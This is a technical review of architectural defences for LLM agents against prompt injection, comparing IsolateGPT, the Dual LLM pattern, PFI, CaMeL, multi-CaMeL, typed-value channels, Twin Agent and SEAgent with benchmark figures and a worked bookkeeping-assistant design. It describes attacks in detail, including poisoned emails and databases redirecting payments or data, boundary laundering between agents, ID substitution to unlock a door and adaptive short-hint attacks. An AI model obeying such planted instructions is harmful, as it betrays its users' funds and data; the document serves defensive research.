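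| Scenario | Single agent | Single agent, JSON | Two agents | Two agents, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of 2 emails | 149 of 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Summary of 10 emails | 211 of 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| 10 emails with document retrieval | 116 of 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Theft of budget figures | 173 of 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All attacks | 649 (100%) | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 (0%) |

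Splitting the agent left far fewer successful attacks than formatting its output did (2 against 92). A single agent that writes JSON still reads the email and holds the sending tool, so a persuasive email can still make it call the tool directly. The drop from 100 per cent somewhat overstates the effect of all three defences, because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had worked and report no second baseline run. A model's output can vary between runs, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a repeat with no defence. That variation does not explain the difference between splitting and formatting.

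Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural and say it holds regardless of how the model behaves. This is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending email. The actor does have one, and injected content leaked into 63.7 per cent of the summaries in the full pipeline. A validator searched the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but it ran in audit mode and let every summary through. Whether the actor sent an unauthorised email therefore depended on how gpt-5-mini responded to the summary. It responded safely every time in the full pipeline, but twice it did not when the summaries were free text. (The leak rate is itself approximate if it rests on the validator's patterns, which could flag a harmless address and miss a reworded instruction.)

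The test also lacked adaptive attacks, as Cheng and Tsao acknowledge. The challenge's participants had attacked a single assistant, so they had no reason to write instructions that would still work on a second model after a first had summarised them. Zero successes in 649 attempts is therefore weak evidence of how the design would hold up against an attacker who knows it, even before accounting for the statistical uncertainty in any such count.

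Cheng and Tsao also do not report how often the divided system completed its legitimate task. An actor that never sent any email would also have scored zero. Hu and colleagues show how much this can matter in a test where agents fixed software bugs from reports containing injected instructions. An undefended agent fixed 61.2 per cent of the bugs and carried out 97.0 per cent of the attacks. When the researchers split the agent in two and blocked all communication from the quarantined agent to the privileged one, both figures fell to zero.

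### Drawing the line by application

An earlier design, *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), put the boundaries around apps. It addresses a risk in assistants such as ChatGPT that load apps from many developers into one context, where a malicious ride-sharing app could instruct the model to inflate a competitor's fares. IsolateGPT runs each app in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request. The hub contains a planner, a language model that selects the apps; a memory of the user's dealings with all of them; and an operator, ordinary code that passes messages.

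Spokes can communicate only through the hub. If the mail app needs a file from the cloud drive, its operator asks the hub for that function, and the hub returns the request and reply formats. The hub then relays the messages with the user's consent. It also compares each request with its own plan and adds a warning to the permission dialog if the request is unexpected.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a system with the same features but no isolation. Without isolation, 20.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent led to a permission dialog, which always included a warning, so the outcome depended on whether the user heeded it. Isolation added less than 30 per cent to the running time for about three quarters of queries, and a sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much with it.

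This boundary does not match the rule about attacker-writable text. A mail app that reads and sends email is a single spoke, and Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within one app. They require the user's consent before irreversible actions such as sending an email, but the user's attention is again the only protection against such attacks.

Ji and colleagues later tested attacks on IsolateGPT while proposing a rival design, SEAgent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.82 per cent against IsolateGPT. This is a good result for isolation, and the researchers had no incentive to exaggerate it.

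The results were much worse when the attacker had poisoned a database from which the system retrieved documents. If the retrieved text went to the hub, attacks succeeded in 43 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of harm. For financial harm, 51 per cent succeeded, about the same as the 50 per cent against the unprotected agent. The hub's planner is a language model, and nothing separated it from the documents. The attack broke Wu and colleagues' assumption that the data in the hub's memory was vetted. But the hub also records interactions with every app, and it is unclear who would vet all of those records.

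When the poisoned text went to spokes instead, attacks succeeded in 3 to 6 per cent of cases. Ji and colleagues attribute these successes to the anonymous spokes that the hub creates for intermediate steps of a longer plan. In their example, the owner of a smart home asks the system to read a message and then give a guest access. The poisoned content from the first step enters an anonymous spoke's context, and the spoke opens the front door. The hub does not flag this because it does not check anonymous spokes' permissions tool by tool.

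Ji and colleagues also measured the effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools. A tool call counted as correct if it and its arguments matched the expected ones.

| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | Average time, no defence and IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 53.95% | 5.26% | 10.8 s and 22.0 s |
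| Two | 79.27% | 37.32% | 18.31% | 10.4 s and 34.1 s |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 5.88% | 15.5 s and 64.4 s |

Wu and colleagues found no loss of function in IsolateGPT, but they used a different benchmark, which Ji and colleagues consider too small and simple. Each team's tests favoured its own system, and Ji and colleagues also rewrote the API-Bank dialogues as single requests. The exact losses may therefore not carry over to other tasks. But both teams found that IsolateGPT took longer as tasks involved more apps, which suggests that crossing boundaries causes the delay. A designer should count how often routine work would cross a proposed boundary before adopting it.

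### Drawing the line by the trust level of the data

Brauchler instead proposes setting the boundary by who wrote the data. He argues that a model deserves exactly as much trust as the least trusted input it receives, which is Biba's low-water mark applied to a context window. The harness can enforce this by changing an agent's privileges according to what it has read. For example, an agent with only the owner's request in its context could make payments, but would lose the payment tool when it opened an email.

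The other way is to send trusted and untrusted work to different models. In Brauchler's example, a user wants to buy a raincoat. A model with few privileges reads the product reviews, which anyone can write, and recommends a coat. The privileged model receives only the coat's identifier, with the untrusted text masked, and the user confirms the purchase. Brauchler presents these methods as the practice of mature organisations but gives no measured success rates.

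For the bookkeeping assistant, dividing by trust level gives mostly the same result as dividing by step, because nearly all untrusted text arrives when the mail reader opens the inbox. The two differ over the bank's transaction list. Checking past payments seems to belong to the payment step, but the reference lines come from strangers, so dividing by trust level keeps the list away from the payment agent. Dividing by application would group the list with the other banking tools. Trust levels are therefore the safest basis for the assignment, though someone has to update the list of sources as the firm adds new ones.

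### Isolating the component that joins the domains

IsolateGPT separated its apps well, but its hub planned for all of them and could be misled. *ACE* (2025), which proposes a rival design, reports more attacks of this kind. Malicious app descriptions manipulated IsolateGPT's planner, and malicious app outputs disrupted or took over the execution of its plans. ACE plans before any app runs, using only trusted components.

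The bookkeeping assistant's planner is in the same position as that hub. It holds no harmful tool, so it satisfies the rule when considered alone, but an attacker who controlled it could direct the payment agent. In the third design step, the mail reader therefore stores its report with the harness, and the planner receives only a status of finished or failed. The harness now connects the domains, but because it is ordinary code, it can copy a report without interpreting its contents.

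The designer also moves the job of editing supplier records to a new records agent. Otherwise, a single compromised agent could change a supplier's account number and then send a payment to the new account.

| Agent | Tools the harness executes for it | Credential, held by the harness | What enters its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Read the inbox; store a report | Read-only token for the mailbox | The planner's assignment; every email |
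| Planner | Assign tasks to the other agents | None | The owner's request; notices that a task has finished or failed |
| Payment agent | Pay a supplier into the account on file | Bank token for payments, without access to the transaction list | The planner's assignment; details released from the report |
| Records agent | Edit supplier records | Token for the supplier database | The planner's assignment; details released from the report |

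The planner can no longer adapt its plan to what the emails contain. Hu and colleagues regard this as a serious handicap in work such as debugging, where an agent must keep revising its approach, but paying invoices involves much the same steps every week. The greater difficulty, shown in the last column, is that the payment agent needs the invoice amount, which the supplier wrote. If the harness released the whole report, the stranger's sentences would again reach the agents that can pay him or change his account number.

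## Controlling what one role may tell another

The payment agent needs the supplier and the amount from each invoice, and only the mail reader has read the invoices. The mail reader can't safely pass these details on in its own words, because an attacker who controls what it reads can largely control what it writes. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned that when one model's output becomes another model's input, it can carry the original attack, unchanged or modified. Summarising does not reliably remove the attack either. In Cheng and Tsao's experiment, injected content leaked into most of the summaries.

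If the mail reader reported nothing, the firm would be safe but nobody would pay the invoices. Designers have therefore tried several restricted channels. The narrowest gives the privileged agent a reference that it can pass on but not open, and the widest gives it a short note in ordinary prose. A wider channel lets the assistant do more work but gives an attacker more opportunity to manipulate it.

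### References in place of text

Willison's design, the Dual LLM pattern, has a privileged model, a quarantined model and a controller, which is ordinary software and corresponds to the harness. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model calls the tool that fetches the email.
2. The controller runs the call, stores the email under a name such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name.
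3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the answer as VAR2 and notifies the privileged model that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

The email never enters the privileged model's context, so its text cannot change which tool the model calls. Willison allowed one exception: the quarantined model may return a category from a fixed list, and the controller checks that the answer is on the list. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it complicates the software and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A mistake in the controller could also leak untrusted text to the privileged model.

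Kim and colleagues built a more complete system of this kind, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI). Its trusted agent holds a credential with the user's full permissions, while its untrusted agent holds a restricted one that by default permits nothing. PFI treats every tool result as untrusted unless the user or the tool's developer has marked its source as trusted. The harness stores each untrusted item in a table and gives the trusted agent a label for it, called a data ID.

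In one of their examples, a user wants the assistant to look up the date and location of an event and email them to someone. A web search returns the address and text of a page, and the trusted agent receives a data ID for each. It can use an ID as a tool argument, and the harness substitutes the original when it executes the call. To extract the date and location, the trusted agent writes a query that gives the page's ID and the format of the answer, here two strings called Date and Location. A fresh untrusted agent reads the page and fills in the fields, and the harness replaces the answers with new IDs that the trusted agent can put in the email. A field name could in principle leak something private to the untrusted agent. Kim and colleagues accept this risk because the trusted agent writes the format without having seen any untrusted text.

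References prevent instructions on a web page from controlling the trusted agent, but the page can still supply false data. If it states the wrong date, the email will repeat it. PFI therefore adds two guardrails that follow fixed rules without using a model. The data-flow guardrail alerts the user when a data ID appears in the final answer or in a call that the untrusted agent has no permission to make. The control-flow guardrail covers requests to act on text that the agent has found, such as an installation guide. For such a request, the trusted agent can ask for an answer of the type "prompt". If the user approves, the harness copies the raw text into the trusted agent's context. Kim and colleagues call this step prompt transformation.

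Across four models from 2024, the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed while also resisting attack rose from 27.84 per cent for an ordinary agent to 55.67 per cent for PFI. On file tasks from AgentBench, where agents work through a command line, it rose from 2.63 to 67.79 per cent, although the reported alert counts imply that this set had only 19 tasks. In the comparison between designs on AgentDojo, PFI reached 61.86 per cent, while a version with data IDs but no guardrails or prompt transformation reached 40.21 per cent. That version blocked planted instructions but let false data through.

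No attack succeeded against PFI, but an attack counted as unsuccessful whenever the user received an alert. By that rule, an agent that asked the user about every tool call also had an attack success rate of zero. PFI's advantage was that it asked less often, 1.49 times per task on AgentDojo instead of 4.11. The result therefore shows that no attack went through without a warning, but how many would have succeeded depends on how users respond to the warnings, which the experiment did not test.

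The results of such comparisons also depend on which attacks are used. Kim and colleagues report that attacks on IsolateGPT succeeded in 72.16 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. However, they used their own implementation of IsolateGPT, changed some of the tasks and added attacks that supply false data, which IsolateGPT does not try to stop.

PFI also made agents less capable and slower. Kim and colleagues examined 108 cases in which the ordinary agent completed a task and PFI did not. The trusted agent had used a data ID incorrectly in 55 per cent of them and written a poor query in another 21 per cent. With PFI, tasks took 63 per cent longer on AgentDojo and about three times as long on AgentBench.

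### Plans written before the reading starts

PFI's trusted agent chooses its calls one at a time, whereas the privileged model in CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The program fetches the email, has a quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder to that address. The quarantined model's answer must have the form of an email address.

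A custom interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted version of Python. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting property control-flow integrity, meaning that the run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one.

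The interpreter also attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though unlike Hardy's tokens they describe data and do not authorise anything by themselves. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so Bob's address carries the tag of the email it came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy for sending email might allow known recipients and require the user's approval for anyone else.

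Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5 per cent against an undefended agent, but the share of completed tasks fell from 61.9 to 30.9 per cent. They had lowered the privileged model's retry limit from ten to three, and they report that the completion rate in the original paper was about 35 per cent.

Policies can reduce usefulness further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes. This loss may be avoidable, since Garby and colleagues' own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also found that secrets can escape CaMeL's tracking through a branch that the program does not take or through a retry loop outside the interpreter.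 *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL also has no language for rules about an entire run, such as a rule that the assistant must eventually either pay or report every invoice.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that running it separately in every agent does not protect the whole system. In their demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent retrieves the records, which contain a planted instruction, and a notification agent sends the message. The orchestrator's privileged model never receives the records, but its program inserts the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent. That agent treats the sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues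 call this boundary laundering.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message into a trusted instruction and a separate set of untrusted values, which the receiving agent's privileged model can refer to but not read. On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that the demonstration is the better reason to separate the channels, since an attacker who knows how the agents communicate can target that path. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested, which suggests that results from older models overstate the loss.

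### Numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list

For jobs like debugging, where a fixed plan is too rigid, Jacob and colleagues let the privileged agent see some of what the quarantined agent found, but only as integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, or choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance. They argue that none of these can hold an instruction that an attacker composed. The privileged agent receives free text only as an opaque reference. They also cap the length of arrays, since an attacker could spell out a message with enough permitted values.

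They built three systems this way. In a shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives the median scores. In a calendar agent, the quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots, while the description of the meeting stays opaque.

The bug-fixing agent is more elaborate. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns a bug category, file numbers, line numbers and the role of each region of code. A planner that has not seen the report uses this information to write three repair plans. A judge model that has seen the report then picks one and returns only its number. The privileged agent carries out the chosen plan.

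| System | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed values | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The first two systems lost nothing because their designers could predict what information the privileged agent would need. Bug reports are less predictable, and a list of line numbers omits much of what a person would explain in words. Even the format that lost a third of the successful repairs took considerable testing to develop.

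The zeros apply only to planted instructions, because Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their threat model. A dishonest reviewer can still give a rival's product a low score, and a false bug report can point to the wrong file. Taking the median score limits the effect of one false review, but not of many.

### Short notes in prose

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent, a pair of nearly identical agents, for tasks where it is hard to predict what information will be needed. The Explore Agent reads untrusted text but cannot take privileged actions, and the Safe Agent takes those actions but cannot read the text. At each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. Because the Explore Agent can see what is already in the Safe Agent's context, the hint only needs to contain what is missing.

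Let T be the trusted text, U the untrusted text, I the history of the Safe Agent's run, and H the hint. An undefended agent would choose the action π(T, U, I), and the Safe Agent chooses π_s(T, H, I). The ideal hint minimises the difference D between the two actions within a length budget b:

min over H of D(π_s(T, H, I), π(T, U, I)), subject to length(H) ≤ b.

The system does not compute this minimum. Instead, the Explore Agent is prompted to send what the Safe Agent is missing, and the harness cuts or blocks any hint over the budget. A second model screens hints for signs of injection, and the Safe Agent's prompt contains a warning not to treat hints as commands.

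| Benchmark | Model | Hint budget (characters) | Tasks completed, undefended and Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended and Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench) | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 61.2% and 62.5% | 97.0% and 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 61.9% and 62.9% | 41.5% and 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 95.0% and 95.0% | 10.0% and 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 96.7% and 93.3% | 26.7% and 3.3% |

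Short hints preserved the agent's ability to fix bugs, whereas typed values had reduced its repairs by a third. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different subsets of the same benchmark. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, however, the completion rate fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent. Twin Agent also cost about twice as much to run on bug fixing.

The attacks in the table were not designed for this defence, so Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. They used an automated method to optimise short hints against the Safe Agent, then planted text in bug reports that made the Explore Agent copy the hints. At least one malicious hint got past the screening model in 57 of 232 runs. The Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of those runs, or 4.7 per cent of all 232.

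When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded, and they describe the original failures as random. This gives a defender little reassurance, because if every rerun had carried the same 4.7 per cent risk, all 55 would still have been safe about 7 per cent of the time. An attacker can also make repeated attempts by sending more than one bug report.

Hu and colleagues state that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. Its security depends on their observation that attacks on the strongest current models need long texts, and on the screening model catching most short ones. In their tests, raising the hint budget made the agent more useful but also made attacks more successful. Someone could still discover a shorter attack that works, whereas a yes-or-no field would remain too small to hold a sentence.

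### Counting what a message can carry

A designer can compare channels by their capacity. A field with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For the bookkeeping assistant, the calculation looks like this:

| Content of the report | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One of 32 known suppliers | 32 | 5 bits |
| An amount | 1,000,000 | about 20 bits |
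| 200 characters from a set of 96 | 96²⁰⁰ | about 1,317 bits |

A supplier and an amount together come to about 25 bits, and the 200-character prose note can carry roughly 53 times as much. Jacob and colleagues' typed format can carry just as much as the note, because its integers have no upper limit and a 397-digit integer can encode any 200-character message. A model probably wouldn't decode such an integer without instructions to do so, but setting a maximum has no downside. A batch of 53 invoices also carries about as much in total as the note, which is a reason to give each invoice a payment agent with a fresh context.

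However, capacity measures only how much an attacker can communicate, not how much harm the attacker can do. The 5-bit supplier field is too small to carry an instruction, but 31 of its 32 possible values are wrong for any given invoice. A dishonest supplier on the list needs to control only those 5 bits to receive a payment meant for another supplier. An attacker who controls the amount field can change £100 to £9,000. A narrow channel keeps the attacker from choosing a new kind of action, but the harness still has to check whether the values are right.

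### A correct plan with the attacker's value

Ji and colleagues demonstrated this problem with CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asks the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access to the ID it contains. But an attacker has added text to the message that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's ID instead. CaMeL makes every call in the planned order and gives the attacker access to the house.

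The case shows that a fixed plan is not enough, a problem CaMeL was designed to address. Willison recounts CaMeL's motivating example, a request to send Bob a document when both Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can substitute his own address. The Dual LLM pattern has no defence against this attack, which CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to prevent.

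For the smart home, the corresponding defense would be a policy on the tool that grants access. The ID inherits the message's tag, so the interpreter can determine that it came from a guest's message and either refuse the call or ask the owner. Ji and colleagues mention no such policy in their account of the attack.

The policy helps only if somebody has written it and the tags distinguish the daughter's ID from the attacker's. If the message system verifies senders, the policy could accept an ID only from a message that the daughter wrote and nobody else could alter. If the owner keeps a list of family IDs, the policy could require the ID to match one on it. But if anyone can leave or edit a message under any name, both IDs have the same tag. CaMeL can then only block the action or prompt the owner, and the owner would have to check with his daughter some other way.

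The firm faces the same choice with its two kinds of payment information. For an ordinary invoice, the account number comes from the firm's own records, so a false email cannot change it. For a change of bank details, the email is the only source of the new number, and no policy based on the number alone can establish whether it is genuine.

### What users give up, and what approval restores

Each channel rules out some legitimate requests:

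| Channel | What untrusted text can influence | Requests that stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque references | Argument values and displayed answers | Following instructions found in a document; choosing the next step from its contents |
| Plan fixed in advance | Argument values, and the choice among branches already in the plan | Carrying out an open-ended list of tasks from an email; changing approach after an unexpected result |
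| Typed values | The next step, through numbers and listed choices | Anything the fields cannot express, such as paying a supplier who is not on the list |
| Short prose | The next step, through any text within the budget | Following a long document whose exact wording matters |

Users do ask assistants to let a stranger's text determine their actions, for example when they ask one to install a program by following its published guide. A system can refuse such a request or ask for approval, but approval again lets untrusted text direct the assistant, which the channel had prevented.

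Approving PFI's two kinds of alert carries different risks. When the user approves a data-flow alert, one value reaches one tool or the final answer, so a false value can do damage only in that use. When the user approves a prompt transformation, untrusted text enters the context of an agent with full permissions and can influence every later call. A designer can therefore let users approve single values but leave out prompt transformation, or restrict the tools available to the agent that follows a document's instructions.

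Frequent prompts also tire users. At PFI's rate of 1.49 alerts per task, someone who gave the assistant 20 tasks a day would see about 30 alerts. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as quickly as possible, and the CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue among the system's limitations. PFI offers a "Trust Always" option, which reduces the number of alerts by accepting all later data with the same recorded attributes. If the only recorded attribute is that the data came from the inbox, choosing this option once would make PFI trust every future email.

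The user's decision also depends on what the prompt displays. PFI shows the raw value, its source and where it will go, which gives the user a basis for deciding. But if the raw value is a paragraph, it can contain the attacker's arguments for approving it. The same risk arises when the assistant displays a summary of an email. Willison noted that such text could persuade a user to copy private data to a website, even if the assistant has no means of sending it.

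For the bookkeeping assistant, the fourth design step fixes the form of the mail reader's report. The harness checks every field and rejects the whole report if one of them fails:

| Field | What the harness accepts | Who sees the value |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Finished or failed | Planner |
| Supplier | One of the 32 on file | Payment agent |
| Amount | A whole number of pence from 1 to 1,000,000 | Payment agent |
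| New account number | 14 digits, released only as a reference | The owner, in an approval prompt |

The harness starts a fresh payment agent for each invoice. The records agent can put the reference to a new account number into its call, but the harness executes the call only after the owner approves. The harness writes the approval prompt from a fixed template, with the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, and an instruction to call the supplier on the phone number already on file. The prompt contains none of the email's prose, and a 14-digit account number is too short to carry a persuasive message. The owner handles invoices from unknown suppliers himself.

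The stranger's text now gets no further than the mail reader. However, the payment and records agents still accept any assignment they receive, because the harness does not yet check which agent sent it or whether that agent was allowed to send it.

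## Restricting which agent may act on whose request

To refuse an assignment from the wrong sender, the harness needs a record of what led each agent to act. Tool lists do not contain this information, so they would not have stopped the smart-lock attack. A harness that records every message and tool result can apply rules to the whole chain of events behind each call before allowing it.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent on this idea. They chose fixed rules because earlier studies showed that adaptive attackers can get past both trained detectors and language models that check other models.

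### The graph, the labels and the policies

SEAgent keeps a directed graph of each round, from a user's request to the final answer. The graph starts with an edge from the user to the first agent. A message adds an edge from sender to recipient. A tool call adds a node, which stores the call's arguments, and an edge from the agent to that node. If the tool returns a result, another edge leads back to the agent. A passage retrieved from a database adds an edge from the database to the agent that receives it.

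Each tool has five labels. The last two columns show the labels that human annotators gave to two tools in InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks.

| Attribute | Possible values | Tool that reads Gmail | Tool that pays a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object it works on | Local, external, physical | External | External |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | High | High |
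| Integrity of its result | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |
| Privacy of its result | General, personal | Personal | General |

Agents have only an integrity label, which is "trusted" if they come from a verified source. Databases have both an integrity label and a privacy label. Because the rules mostly refer to labels, someone who adds a tool usually only has to label it.

A policy has three lines. The goal is to deny the call, allow it or ask the user. The path is a pattern of nodes joined by arrows, in which an asterisk can stand for any node. The rule is a condition on the labels, or on the text of an argument. Ji and colleagues wrote four policies for their tests, all with the goal "deny":

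| Threat | Where the path starts | Call that SEAgent blocks at its end |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | An external tool with unfiltered results | Writing or executing, at moderate or high sensitivity |
| Theft of data by email | A highly sensitive tool that returns personal data | Sending an email |
| Poisoned database | A database with unfiltered content | Any tool above low sensitivity |
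| Untrusted agent or confused deputy | An unverified agent | Any tool above low sensitivity |

Before each tool call, SEAgent sorts the policies from most to least specific path. It applies the first policy whose path occurs in the graph and whose rule holds. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call.

When the goal is "ask", the user sees the path and a short explanation, and can refuse, allow the call once or always allow that pattern. Choosing "always allow" creates a new policy that takes priority over older ones. This would be risky for the bookkeeping assistant, because genuine and forged emails follow the same path. An exception the owner grants for a genuine email could also let a forged one through.

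### A blocked payment

The owner already has to approve a change of account number, but payments into an account on file need no approval. Suppose a programmer later moves the assistant to a framework where any agent can message any other, and a dishonest supplier sends an email designed to exploit this. The graph grows as follows:

1. The owner asks the planner to pay this week's invoices (owner → planner).
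2. The planner assigns the inbox to the mail reader (planner → mail reader).
3. The mail reader calls the inbox tool, which returns the emails (mail reader → inbox tool → mail reader).
4. Misled by the supplier's email, the mail reader tells the payment agent to pay that supplier £9,000 (mail reader → payment agent).
5. The payment agent calls the payment tool (payment agent → payment tool).

Before executing the last call, the harness finds the path inbox tool → mail reader → payment agent → payment tool. This policy blocks it:

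```
Goal: deny
Path: tool:$A -> agent:$B -> agent:$C -> tool:$D
Rule: A.integrity == "UNFILTERED" AND D.sensitivity == "HIGH"
```

An invoice's ordinary route passes through the stored report. If the harness gives the report store its own tool node, that route has five nodes and the policy does not match it. The store can also count as trusted because the harness has checked every field, but "trusted" means only that the fields have the right form.

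The path has to name both agents because SEAgent's published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of nodes. The policy against indirect prompt injection has the pattern tool → * → tool, which covers one agent that reads and then acts, but not two agents in a row. Ji and colleagues say that the asterisk also covers indirect routes, so their software may match more paths than the published algorithm does. An engineer who copies the policies should test them on chains of several lengths, including an untrusted agent that calls a sensitive tool directly.

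Letting the asterisk stand for several nodes would cause a different problem. If one agent read an emailed invoice and paid it, the policy against indirect prompt injection would block the payment, because the labels in the first table meet all the policy's conditions. With the broader asterisk, the policy would also block the firm's divided assistant from paying, and the firm would need a more specific policy to let ordinary invoices through.

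### What carries over to the next round

At the end of each round, SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' contexts. If it kept the graph, an email the owner read in the morning would still count against a payment he requested in the afternoon. If it cleared the graph but kept the contexts, an instruction to do something "on the next request" could survive with no trace in the graph for the rules to match.

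Some requests depend on earlier ones, so a component called SEMemory keeps a log of user requests, tool results and retrieved passages. For each new request, a language model picks the relevant entries and returns only their numbers. The harness copies those entries into the new context and draws an edge from each entry's source to the agent. An attacker may still mislead the model into picking a harmful entry, but the edge will show where that entry came from.

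The rebuilt graph shows only the immediate source. If a trusted note-taking tool repeated part of an email in one round, the next round's graph would show the note-taking tool but not the inbox, so a rule about emails would not trigger.

### How well SEAgent worked

Ji and colleagues extended InjecAgent with attacks through poisoned databases. Against an undefended agent, attacks through tool results succeeded 7 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the type of harm, and attacks through databases 50 to 80 per cent. On AgentDojo, 39.14 per cent of attacks succeeded. SEAgent reduced all these rates to zero. In most InjecAgent categories, its policies fired about as often as attacks had succeeded without them, which suggests that the injections still changed the model's output and the harness stopped the resulting calls.

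The paper does not report how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks SEAgent completed. A related experiment suggests that the completion rate could fall sharply. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that refuses consequential calls once untrusted content has entered the context and restricts where confidential data may go. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.0 to 32.2 per cent. SEAgent's rules are narrower, so its completion rate may fall less.

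Ji and colleagues measured performance on ordinary tasks with API-Bank instead. One test used the same single requests as their test of IsolateGPT, with SEMemory off. The other kept the original dialogues and used SEMemory to supply the earlier turns. The table shows the share of correct tool calls.

| Tools needed | Single requests: no defence | Single requests: SEAgent | False alarms | Dialogues: no defence | Dialogues: SEAgent with memory |
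|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% | 66.67% | 77.78% |

False alarms were rare, but with the memory module on, correctness on two-tool tasks dropped by 24 percentage points. Ji and colleagues see no noticeable loss of usability and call the change in the overall average, from 72.97 to 68.29 per cent, modest, but that average obscures the drop on two-tool tasks. They do not explain this drop. If the memory model had simply left out useful entries, the longer tasks should presumably have suffered too. They also do not report a false-alarm rate for the dialogues. The average time for a two-tool task rose from 1.8 to 5.6 seconds.

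The evidence on multi-agent systems is weaker because Ji and colleagues demonstrated SEAgent's defence against attacks between agents only by case study. SEAgent blocked the smart-lock attack because the search agent was labelled "unfiltered" and the unlocking tool "high sensitivity". The researchers did not measure success rates for such attacks, saying that no large benchmark existed.

Second, the multi-agent tests of ordinary work skipped labelling and policy enforcement. A language model simulated the tools in these tests, which covered travel and mortgage scenarios with nine and five agents respectively, so there were no real tools to label. The share of goals achieved rose from 71.97 to 74.24 per cent in travel and from 52.46 to 63.11 per cent in mortgages, while token use fell by at least 30 per cent. The policies cannot have caused these gains, which Ji and colleagues credit partly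 to SEMemory. The runs also do not show how often the rules would interrupt agents that need to cooperate. Checking was fast in these runs, taking under six milliseconds on average.

### Fixing the order of work in advance

SEAgent forbids certain paths and allows everything else. A designer can instead list the permitted steps before any agent reads untrusted text, and refuse the rest. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single agent's tool calls.

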